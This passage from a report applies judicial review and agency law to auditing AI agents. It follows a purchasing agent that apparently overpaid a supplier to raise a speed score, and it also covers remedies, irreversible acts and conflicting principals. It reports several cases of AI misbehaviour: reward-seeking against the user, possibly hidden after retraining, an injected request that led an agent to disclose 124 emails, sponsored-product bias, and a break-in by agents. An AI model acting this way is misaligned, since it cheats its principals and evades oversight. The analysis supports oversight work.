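The unchanged reruns can't show whether an irrelevant edit would have affected the agent too, so the manager should test this by deleting an unrelated line. The 95% interval accounts only for random variation, not mistakes in the simulation. The results also don't show that the agent knew it was doing anything wrong.

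### When the result would have been the same

When the pensions case reached the Court of Appeal in 2012, English judges could let an unlawful decision stand only if the result would inevitably have been the same. Parliament lowered that standard in the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, which added section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. Judges must now refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant "would not have been substantially different". They may still grant one for reasons of exceptional public interest.

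In *Bradbury*, the planning permission stood because the planning committee had already imposed essentially the same conditions that the finished assessments required. The Home Secretary lost in *Hippolyte* (2025), which UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) describes. She had refused a woman from St Lucia permission to stay under a scheme for Commonwealth families without considering whether to waive a residence rule. The first judge thought she would have refused even if she had considered a waiver. The Court of Appeal disagreed because there was no evidence of what she would have done, and the judge had in effect made the decision for her.

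In *Bradbury*, the court warned judges not to predict what an official would have done without the mistake, because they may drift into deciding the merits themselves. They should instead look at how the mistake affected the decision actually taken. An auditor can more safely ask what an AI agent would have done without the mistake, because the agent makes the decision again in a rerun and the auditor only counts the results. In the example, the agent chose B in 31% of reruns without the speed score, so the same outcome was not highly likely.

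The operator could still argue that the outcome was not *substantially* different, since the laboratory would have received the same tips on the same day for £96 less. That may be a fair point for one order, but if the agent places 200 such orders a year, they cost the laboratory an extra £19,200.

Whoever wants the decision to stand should have to produce the evidence. *Making a difference?* (Green and Rowlands, 2026), a survey of these cases by two barristers, advises public bodies to give the court a full account of how they decided in a witness statement, rather than leave it to their lawyers' arguments. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a set of reruns that outsiders can repeat.

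Courts have been stricter about ulterior motives. In April 2012 Transport for London (TfL) refused to run a Christian group's bus advertisement suggesting that gay people can change their orientation. TfL's chairman, Mayor of London Boris Johnson, was standing for re-election. After the group lost its first case, an email emerged stating that Johnson had instructed TfL to pull the advertisement. TfL argued that a remedy would be pointless because TfL would inevitably make the same decision again, according to the blog post *Red bus caught in crossfire of gay/not-gay free speech fracas* (2014).

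The Court of Appeal did not accept this in *Core Issues Trust v Transport for London* (2014). According to the WLR Daily summary, courts should be reluctant to refuse a remedy on this ground, particularly when someone has used a power for an ulterior motive. The judges thought TfL could justify a ban on other grounds, but they sent the case back for an inquiry into the Mayor's role. If the Mayor had given the instruction or the purpose was improper, the judge would have to quash the decision, though TfL could then lawfully ban the advertisement again. *Court of Appeal Ruling on Core Issues vs TfL* (2014) reproduces these passages.

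This is justified, though it may look like a waste of time. If a respectable alternative reason were always enough to save a decision, officials could use their powers for election campaigns whenever such a reason was available.

The group eventually lost in July 2014, when the judge found that the Mayor had expressed a strong opinion but given no instruction, and that he had not been trying to help his campaign. According to the Law Gazette, one reason for the second finding was that he would have responded the same way outside an election. The judge used this but-for question to decide whether the Mayor had an improper purpose, not to excuse one.

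It is unclear how much of this strictness remains under section 31(2A), which took effect the following year and contains no exception for ulterior motives. A judge could treat a serious abuse as a matter of exceptional public interest. But Green and Rowlands conclude from *Coulthard*, a 2025 case about dangerous dogs, that no type of case qualifies automatically.

### Remedies and what an operator can do instead

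Most of the ways in which the law deals with an unlawful decision have a rough equivalent for an AI agent.

| Legal response | Operator's option | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quashing the decision | Reverse the act | Cancel the order with B, then choose a supplier again |
| Severing the unlawful part | Reverse part of the act | Return any boxes the laboratory didn't need |
| Ratification | Approve the act afterwards | The manager accepts the extra £96 |
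| Refusing a remedy | Let the act stand and record the fault | Appropriate if the agent had still chosen B in nearly every run without the score |
| Forbidding similar acts | Narrow the agent's powers, or suspend it | Require approval for the dearer of two equivalent suppliers |
| No close equivalent | Retrain or reconfigure the agent | Remove the speed score |

A quashed decision normally counts as invalid from the moment the official made it, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains. Since 2022, English judges have also been able to delay the cancellation or limit its effect to the future. In a 2023 case involving Kent County Council, the judge delayed the cancellation and continued to monitor compliance, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Suspended quashing orders and rolling judicial review*. Delay would suit an agent's standing order for a gas that an experiment needs. The manager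 could end the order in three weeks, once another supplier is ready.

Severance works only if what remains makes sense on its own. In *DPP v Hutchinson* (1990), the minister made byelaws that kept everyone out of the Greenham Common air base, although he had no power to interfere with local people's rights over the common. The House of Lords refused to save the byelaws by exempting those people, because rules for a base they could walk through would have been completely different. Similarly, the manager can send back surplus boxes, but she can't keep the order and replace B with A.

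Ratification is easier for the manager than it was for the dock labour board. A principal can usually adopt an agent's unauthorised act if the principal had the power to authorise it and knows the important facts. The manager meets the first condition because she may spend up to £25,000 per order. To meet the second, she should know that the agent was probably trying to raise a score, as well as that the tips cost £96 more.

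Approval after the fact can also make an audit pointless. The Estates Gazette reports on a property owner whose permission for an extension was being challenged in court. He obtained a second, "retrospective" permission for a larger extension, although the builders hadn't started. Nobody challenged the second permission in time, so the court had to consider whether a remedy against the first would make any difference.

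In *Coulthard v Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2025), the Court of Appeal reviewed restrictions on XL Bully dogs that the government had imposed without properly considering the effect on groups such as disabled owners. The government completed a proper assessment in May 2024, months after it had become a crime to keep one of the dogs without an exemption. Largely because of that assessment, the trial judge found it highly likely that the outcome would have been the same, and the Court of Appeal left the ban in place. An assessment made after a decision is less reliable, because people tend to find that the decisions they have already made were right. The manager should therefore record the audit's finding before anyone decides whether to approve the order.

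These remedies deal with one order, but the agent will keep placing orders. The easiest fix is to remove the speed score, which would cut B's share to about 31%, judging by the reruns. That is still high for a supplier that charges more for the same tips, so the manager should also narrow the agent's powers, for example by requiring her approval to pay more than 5% above the cheapest equivalent offer.

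Retraining the model is a bigger step that usually only its developer can take. It makes sense if the agent pursues whatever score it is given, because removing one score would not fix that. Retraining could backfire if the model learns to stop mentioning scores in its reasoning but keeps pursuing them. So after retraining, someone should repeat the reruns as well as read the new traces.

Suspending an agent stops its useful orders along with the bad ones, so buying an overpriced box of tips doesn't justify it. Tampering with a log would, and so would an improper purpose behind irreversible acts. The operator can act before the audit finishes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes milder measures for an agent that is still running, such as pausing it, narrowing its permissions or referring its next action to a person.

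### Acts that nobody can undo, and people who relied on them

People can always delete the recent part of an agent's working memory and start again from an earlier point, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that they can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. The paper defines an act as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much.

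An agent can sometimes compensate for an action that it can't reverse. If it has sent a mistaken notice, it can send a cancellation, but people will already have read the notice. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore proposes that the screen where users roll back an agent's work should clearly mark the effects that it can't automatically put right. Otherwise, an "undo" button that reverses four steps out of five could lead the user to think that it had reversed the fifth too.

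How far an act can be undone often depends on how soon someone tries. The manager can cancel the tips free of charge until B dispatches them, and return them at her own expense for a few weeks after that, but not once someone has opened the boxes. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes declaring in advance, for each action an agent can take, what would reverse it, who may do so, what it would cost and how long it would remain possible. The laboratory could attach such a list to the mandate. When the agent acts, it also has to record what a reversal would need, such as the order number. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, describes rollback as their rarest capability, and rolling back payments or deletions as rarer still.

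When reversal would do too much damage, a court can declare that an official acted unlawfully and leave the decision standing. The judges did this in *Hurley and Moore* (2012), a case about higher university tuition fees in England, to avoid what they called "administrative chaos", according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. An operator can likewise declare that an agent acted wrongly when it deleted the only copy of a file. The finding won't bring the file back, but it helps decide who should pay for the loss and whether the agent keeps its power to delete.

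Reversal can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, a judge deciding whether to delay or limit a quashing order must consider people who would benefit from quashing the decision and people who relied on it. B relied on the order for tips when it packed and shipped them. It had no reason to doubt the agent's authority, so it can probably hold the university to the contract whatever the audit finds. The loss should normally fall on the laboratory, or on the developer if their contract allows, because they chose the agent and its scoring.

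In the swaps case, by contrast, the contracts were void even though the banks had believed them valid. That rule protects local taxpayers from debts their council had no power to take on. The laboratory needs that protection less because it can build limits into its purchasing software before an order goes out. B's claim would be weaker if it had known about the speed score and introduced instant confirmation to win orders at a higher price.

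## Whether government is the right comparison

Most of the tests in this report come from cases about government officials, and some come from the law of trusts and companies. Scholars disagree about which body of law suits AI agents best. Some start from administrative law, which governs public agencies, and others from agency law, the private law about people who act for someone else, such as brokers and sales agents.

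### Agencies that know more than their overseers

Caputo (2025) argues for administrative law as the comparison. Legislatures create agencies to deal with specialised problems, so an agency usually knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it. An agency can also drift from its public purpose, for example when the industry it regulates gains too much influence over it. AI systems may share both features, and Caputo draws five lessons from the comparison.

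1. Overseers can balance an agency's usefulness against the risk that it pursues its own aims. If they interfere too much, they lose the benefit of delegating.
2. They should delegate for specific and limited purposes, and keep some matters for themselves.
3. Procedures can partly make up for what overseers don't understand. A judge who can't tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check that the agency gave reasons and considered the evidence.
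4. The public should take part. American agencies must give people a chance to comment on proposed rules, and those people may know things that officials don't.
5. Relying on someone else's expertise is often sensible. Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do the agencies' work.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. He accepts that administrative law is often vague, that it is in upheaval, and that in many areas it doesn't fit the problems of governing AI. He is also writing about using AI to help govern AI, a very different task from buying gloves for a laboratory.

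The lesson about procedures is the most useful here, because a laboratory manager may also be unable to judge every choice her agent makes. But the two features Caputo starts from also occur outside government. A broker, for example, also knows more than his client and may prefer the deal with the higher commission. Kolt starts from much the same problems but turns to private law.

### What agency law adds

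Kolt relies on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law. Under it, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. This duty fills gaps in the instructions, so the principal doesn't have to list every way an agent might exploit them. The agent must also make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want to know, and must sometimes ask what an instruction means. Public law offers less guidance on this, because an official serves the public under a statute and has no single client to consult.

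The duty to pass on facts covers a failure that the tests for excess of power and improper purpose can miss. Suppose the laboratory's agent learns that a supplier is about to go bankrupt and stops ordering from it. The manager, unaware of this, signs a two-year contract with the same supplier. The agent stayed within its mandate and had no improper purpose, but a loyal agent would have told her.

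Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, pay more attention to outsiders. They distinguish an agent's actual authority, which comes from what the principal tells the agent, from its apparent authority, which comes from what the principal leads others to believe. Actual authority includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose a principal asks an agent to send a document overnight for up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 am. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has been unreliable lately, but it may not spend $150.

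Apparent authority can bind the principal even when the agent had no actual authority. If a company gives someone the title of vice-president, a business card and purchase orders with his name on them, a supplier may be able to hold the company to a large contract he had no permission to sign.

### The farmers who believed the government's agent

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins. Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) shows where the two bodies of law differ. In March 1945 some Idaho farmers applied to a government-owned corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the county committee that acted as its local agent that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which were winter wheat land. The committee said the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted their application, which didn't mention the reseeding. In July a drought destroyed most of the crop. The corporation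 refused to pay because its published regulations excluded reseeded wheat, which the farmers hadn't known.

The Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but held by five votes to four that the government did not, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority. Congress had let the corporation set conditions on the use of public money, and a local committee couldn't waive them by mistake. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the official register of regulations, since a farmer who tried to read it all "would never get time to plant any crops". The rule still applies, and *Authority to Settle*, a US government guide, warns that people who deal with an agency must make sure that its representative has actual authority.

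Suppose the shop's complaints agent, which may refund up to £50, promises a customer £400. The agent has exceeded its power under either body of law. Under the rule in *Merrill*, the customer has no claim to the £400, but under agency law she could probably hold the shop to the promise if the shop had presented the agent as able to settle complaints and she had no reason to doubt the amount. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on a university law journal's site, applies the same idea to a business whose chatbot gave a customer an invalid code. It considers what the business had led customers to believe the chatbot could do, not what the business had allowed it to do.

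The private rule is fairer in most cases involving AI agents. The shop chose the agent and could have capped its payments, while the customer could not read its mandate. The public-law test is still useful for deciding whether the agent exceeded its mandate. An auditor can apply it first, then use agency law to decide whether the shop or the customer bears the loss.

### Several principals with different aims

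Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that agency law fits AI agents at all. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but several companies may shape an AI agent's behaviour before anyone uses it. One trains the model, another may host it, and a third writes its standing instructions and connects it to tools. An employer can only give a human agent instructions, but the company that trains a model also shapes how it reasons. Outsiders can also influence an AI agent by planting instructions in text that it reads. In one case the paper cites, someone who was not the agent's owner called a request urgent, and the agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information.

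An official has one statute to consult, and a court can settle its meaning. The meaning can still be disputed, since many statutes are compromises, and the judges in the tariff case and *Padfield* disagreed about what the statutes before them meant. An AI agent, by contrast, may be following instructions from two companies and from a user who has never seen the companies' instructions.

The test for excess of power can still work when several parties instruct an agent, if someone ranks their instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 put the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. A reviewer can then check whether the user's request covers the act and whether any higher instruction forbids it. The stranger who asked for the emails had no place in the ranking, so the agent exceeded its power by disclosing them, even if it couldn't tell who was asking.

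The test of proper purpose is harder to apply. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it for $450 from another seller, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. This purpose is improper under the user's instructions but authorised under the company's, so even a perfect court couldn't apply the test without first deciding whose instructions count. The scenario is plausible, since Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

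Under agency law, an agent can serve principals with conflicting interests only if all of them give informed consent. Kolt thinks getting that consent would be highly impractical for a popular system, which might have millions of users. A more modest rule would be to judge purposes by the user's mandate and treat any aim the company hasn't disclosed to the user as unauthorised. The manager did something similar when she audited the order for pipette tips, judging it by her own mandate rather than by the speed score the developer had chosen.

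*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, considers treating the company that provides the service as the legal agent, fully responsible for what its software does. This would give a cheated user someone to sue, but it would not settle which of two conflicting purposes an auditor should use.

### No independent court

A judge with no stake in an official's decision may review it. For most AI agents, only the organisation that runs them reviews their decisions. The laboratory manager writes the mandate, audits the orders and chooses the remedy, like a minister hearing challenges to his own decisions. She may be too lenient about an improper order that saved her money, or too harsh about a proper one she regrets.

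This is mainly a problem with the institution. Comparing an order with a £5,000 limit doesn't require a judge, and government lawyers try to apply the courts' tests before a decision goes out. The university could ask its finance office to do the audits, but it would also have to decide how much power to give the reviewers. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) suggests that a power to overrule an agent works best for duties that a reviewer can check from a short record, such as staying within a budget and within the limits of the agent's authority. Broader review is easier to justify when the aim is discretionary, the agent is rarely right and the reviewers have been shown to be good at spotting choices that are permitted but poor. Judges similarly distinguish between whether a decision is lawful and whether it is a good one.

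Under Caputo's plan for auditing government AI, courts and the legislature would decide what an audit must cover, and auditors would do only the technical evaluation that the courts and legislature can't do themselves. This would keep an independent body in charge without requiring judges to understand the model.

The words "incidental" and "material" in the tests are harder to apply without a court. Lawyers have a reasonable idea of what they mean because judges have published decisions about them for generations, but a reviewer in a laboratory has no comparable record. The university can keep a file of its own rulings and follow them in later audits, but the file would take years to become useful. Until then, its reviewers should expect to disagree about these words more often than judges do.

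### An agent with no career or assets to lose

An official who misuses a power may lose a career over it. Cheong and colleagues write that an AI agent has no reputation or freedom to lose. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A fine would therefore deter an agent only if somebody had made it care about money. That could backfire, because an agent with its own finances to protect would have a reason to put them before its principal's.

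Courts use these tests mainly to decide whether an act stands, so the tests can still work where one that relied on punishing people would fail. The manager can cancel an order whether or not the agent minds. But she can't deter the agent with a possible penalty, so she needs something else in its place.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid. They look to software to prevent those harms, partly through the interfaces an agent must use to deal with other systems. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, the law should require developers to design agents that refuse to break it, even for their principals. They point out that the law also restricts companies before they do wrong, by granting charters only for lawful purposes.

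The people behind an agent can still lose money, which gives them a reason to control it. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a US appeals court held in August 2026 that an AI agent is a "tool, not a person" under the federal hacking statute. Goryachev notes, however, that the case continues.

Kolt also argues that human agents tend to go wrong because of their motives, while AI agents often go wrong because they aren't competent enough. If incompetence were the only cause, the purpose test would rarely help, because an agent that misreads a stock list has no improper purpose. Incompetence explains many mistakes, but it doesn't seem to explain the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because those agents didn't lack competence.

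### Thousands of copies

A company can run thousands of copies of an agent, each working faster than anyone can read its trace. But judges don't review most official decisions either. They hear a few cases, and officials apply the rulings to their other decisions.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that agents in different roles are likely to run on a handful of underlying models and share those models' traits. An improper purpose in one copy of a model is therefore a good reason to look for it in the others, and one change may fix them all. But a monitor built on the same model may share the fault it is supposed to catch.

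Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 1% of them have an improper purpose. A reviewer who examines 300 at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one improper action. She still has to recognise it, and by then the agents will have taken about 100 improper actions. That may be tolerable for small refunds but not for deleted records. Speed therefore rules out having a person review every action and makes later review a poor safeguard for irreversible ones, but a reviewer can still apply either test to a sample.

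Speed affects the two tests differently. Software can check a limit before a fast and irreversible act, but nobody can rerun the agent 200 times first to find out its purpose, so the principal has to rely mostly on limits.

The test for excess of power also has a gap when an agent runs in many copies, because it is usually applied to one act at a time. If 1,000 copies of the laboratory's agent each place a £4,000 order for a different need, every order is below the £5,000 limit, but the university has spent £4 million. A mandate for an agent that can run in many copies should grant the power to all of them together and limit their total spending.

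### Limits that protect the public

Many limits on official power protect people other than the body that granted it. The rule in the 1921 milk case protects the public from charges Parliament hasn't authorised, and the rule in *Merrill* protects Congress's control over public money. A private principal may have nobody else to protect. The laboratory manager can waive a limit that exists only for the laboratory's benefit, and she has no reason to invite public comment before changing her glove supplier.

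The tests still apply despite this difference, because the purpose rule began with family trusts and never depended on democracy. But passing them means less when the agent works for a private principal. Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to refuse refunds that the shop legally owes. An agent that obeys has stayed within its instructions and served the purpose its principal gave it, so an audit against the mandate would find no fault. The customers would have to rely on consumer law. Kolt similarly warns that an agent devoted to one user may harm everyone else, for example by charging some customers unfairly high prices.

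The difference also weakens the case for strict rules. English judges require Parliament to use clear words when it overrides fundamental rights, partly so that it has to face the political consequences. That reason doesn't apply in a laboratory, so the manager can relax the rule wherever mistakes do little harm.

Public law already applies to AI agents that government departments use, so someone running a benefits office has less freedom than a private user to decide what an agent may do. Blycha and colleagues warn that a court may set aside a decision made by a department's AI agent, and that an output may not legally be a decision unless an authorised officer has adopted it. They cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used a computer to calculate welfare debts, many of them wrongly, and ended in restitution, compensation and a Royal Commission. A department can't waive claimants' rights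 in an agent's mandate, and it can't always fix an agent's overreach by approving it afterwards, as the dock labour board found.
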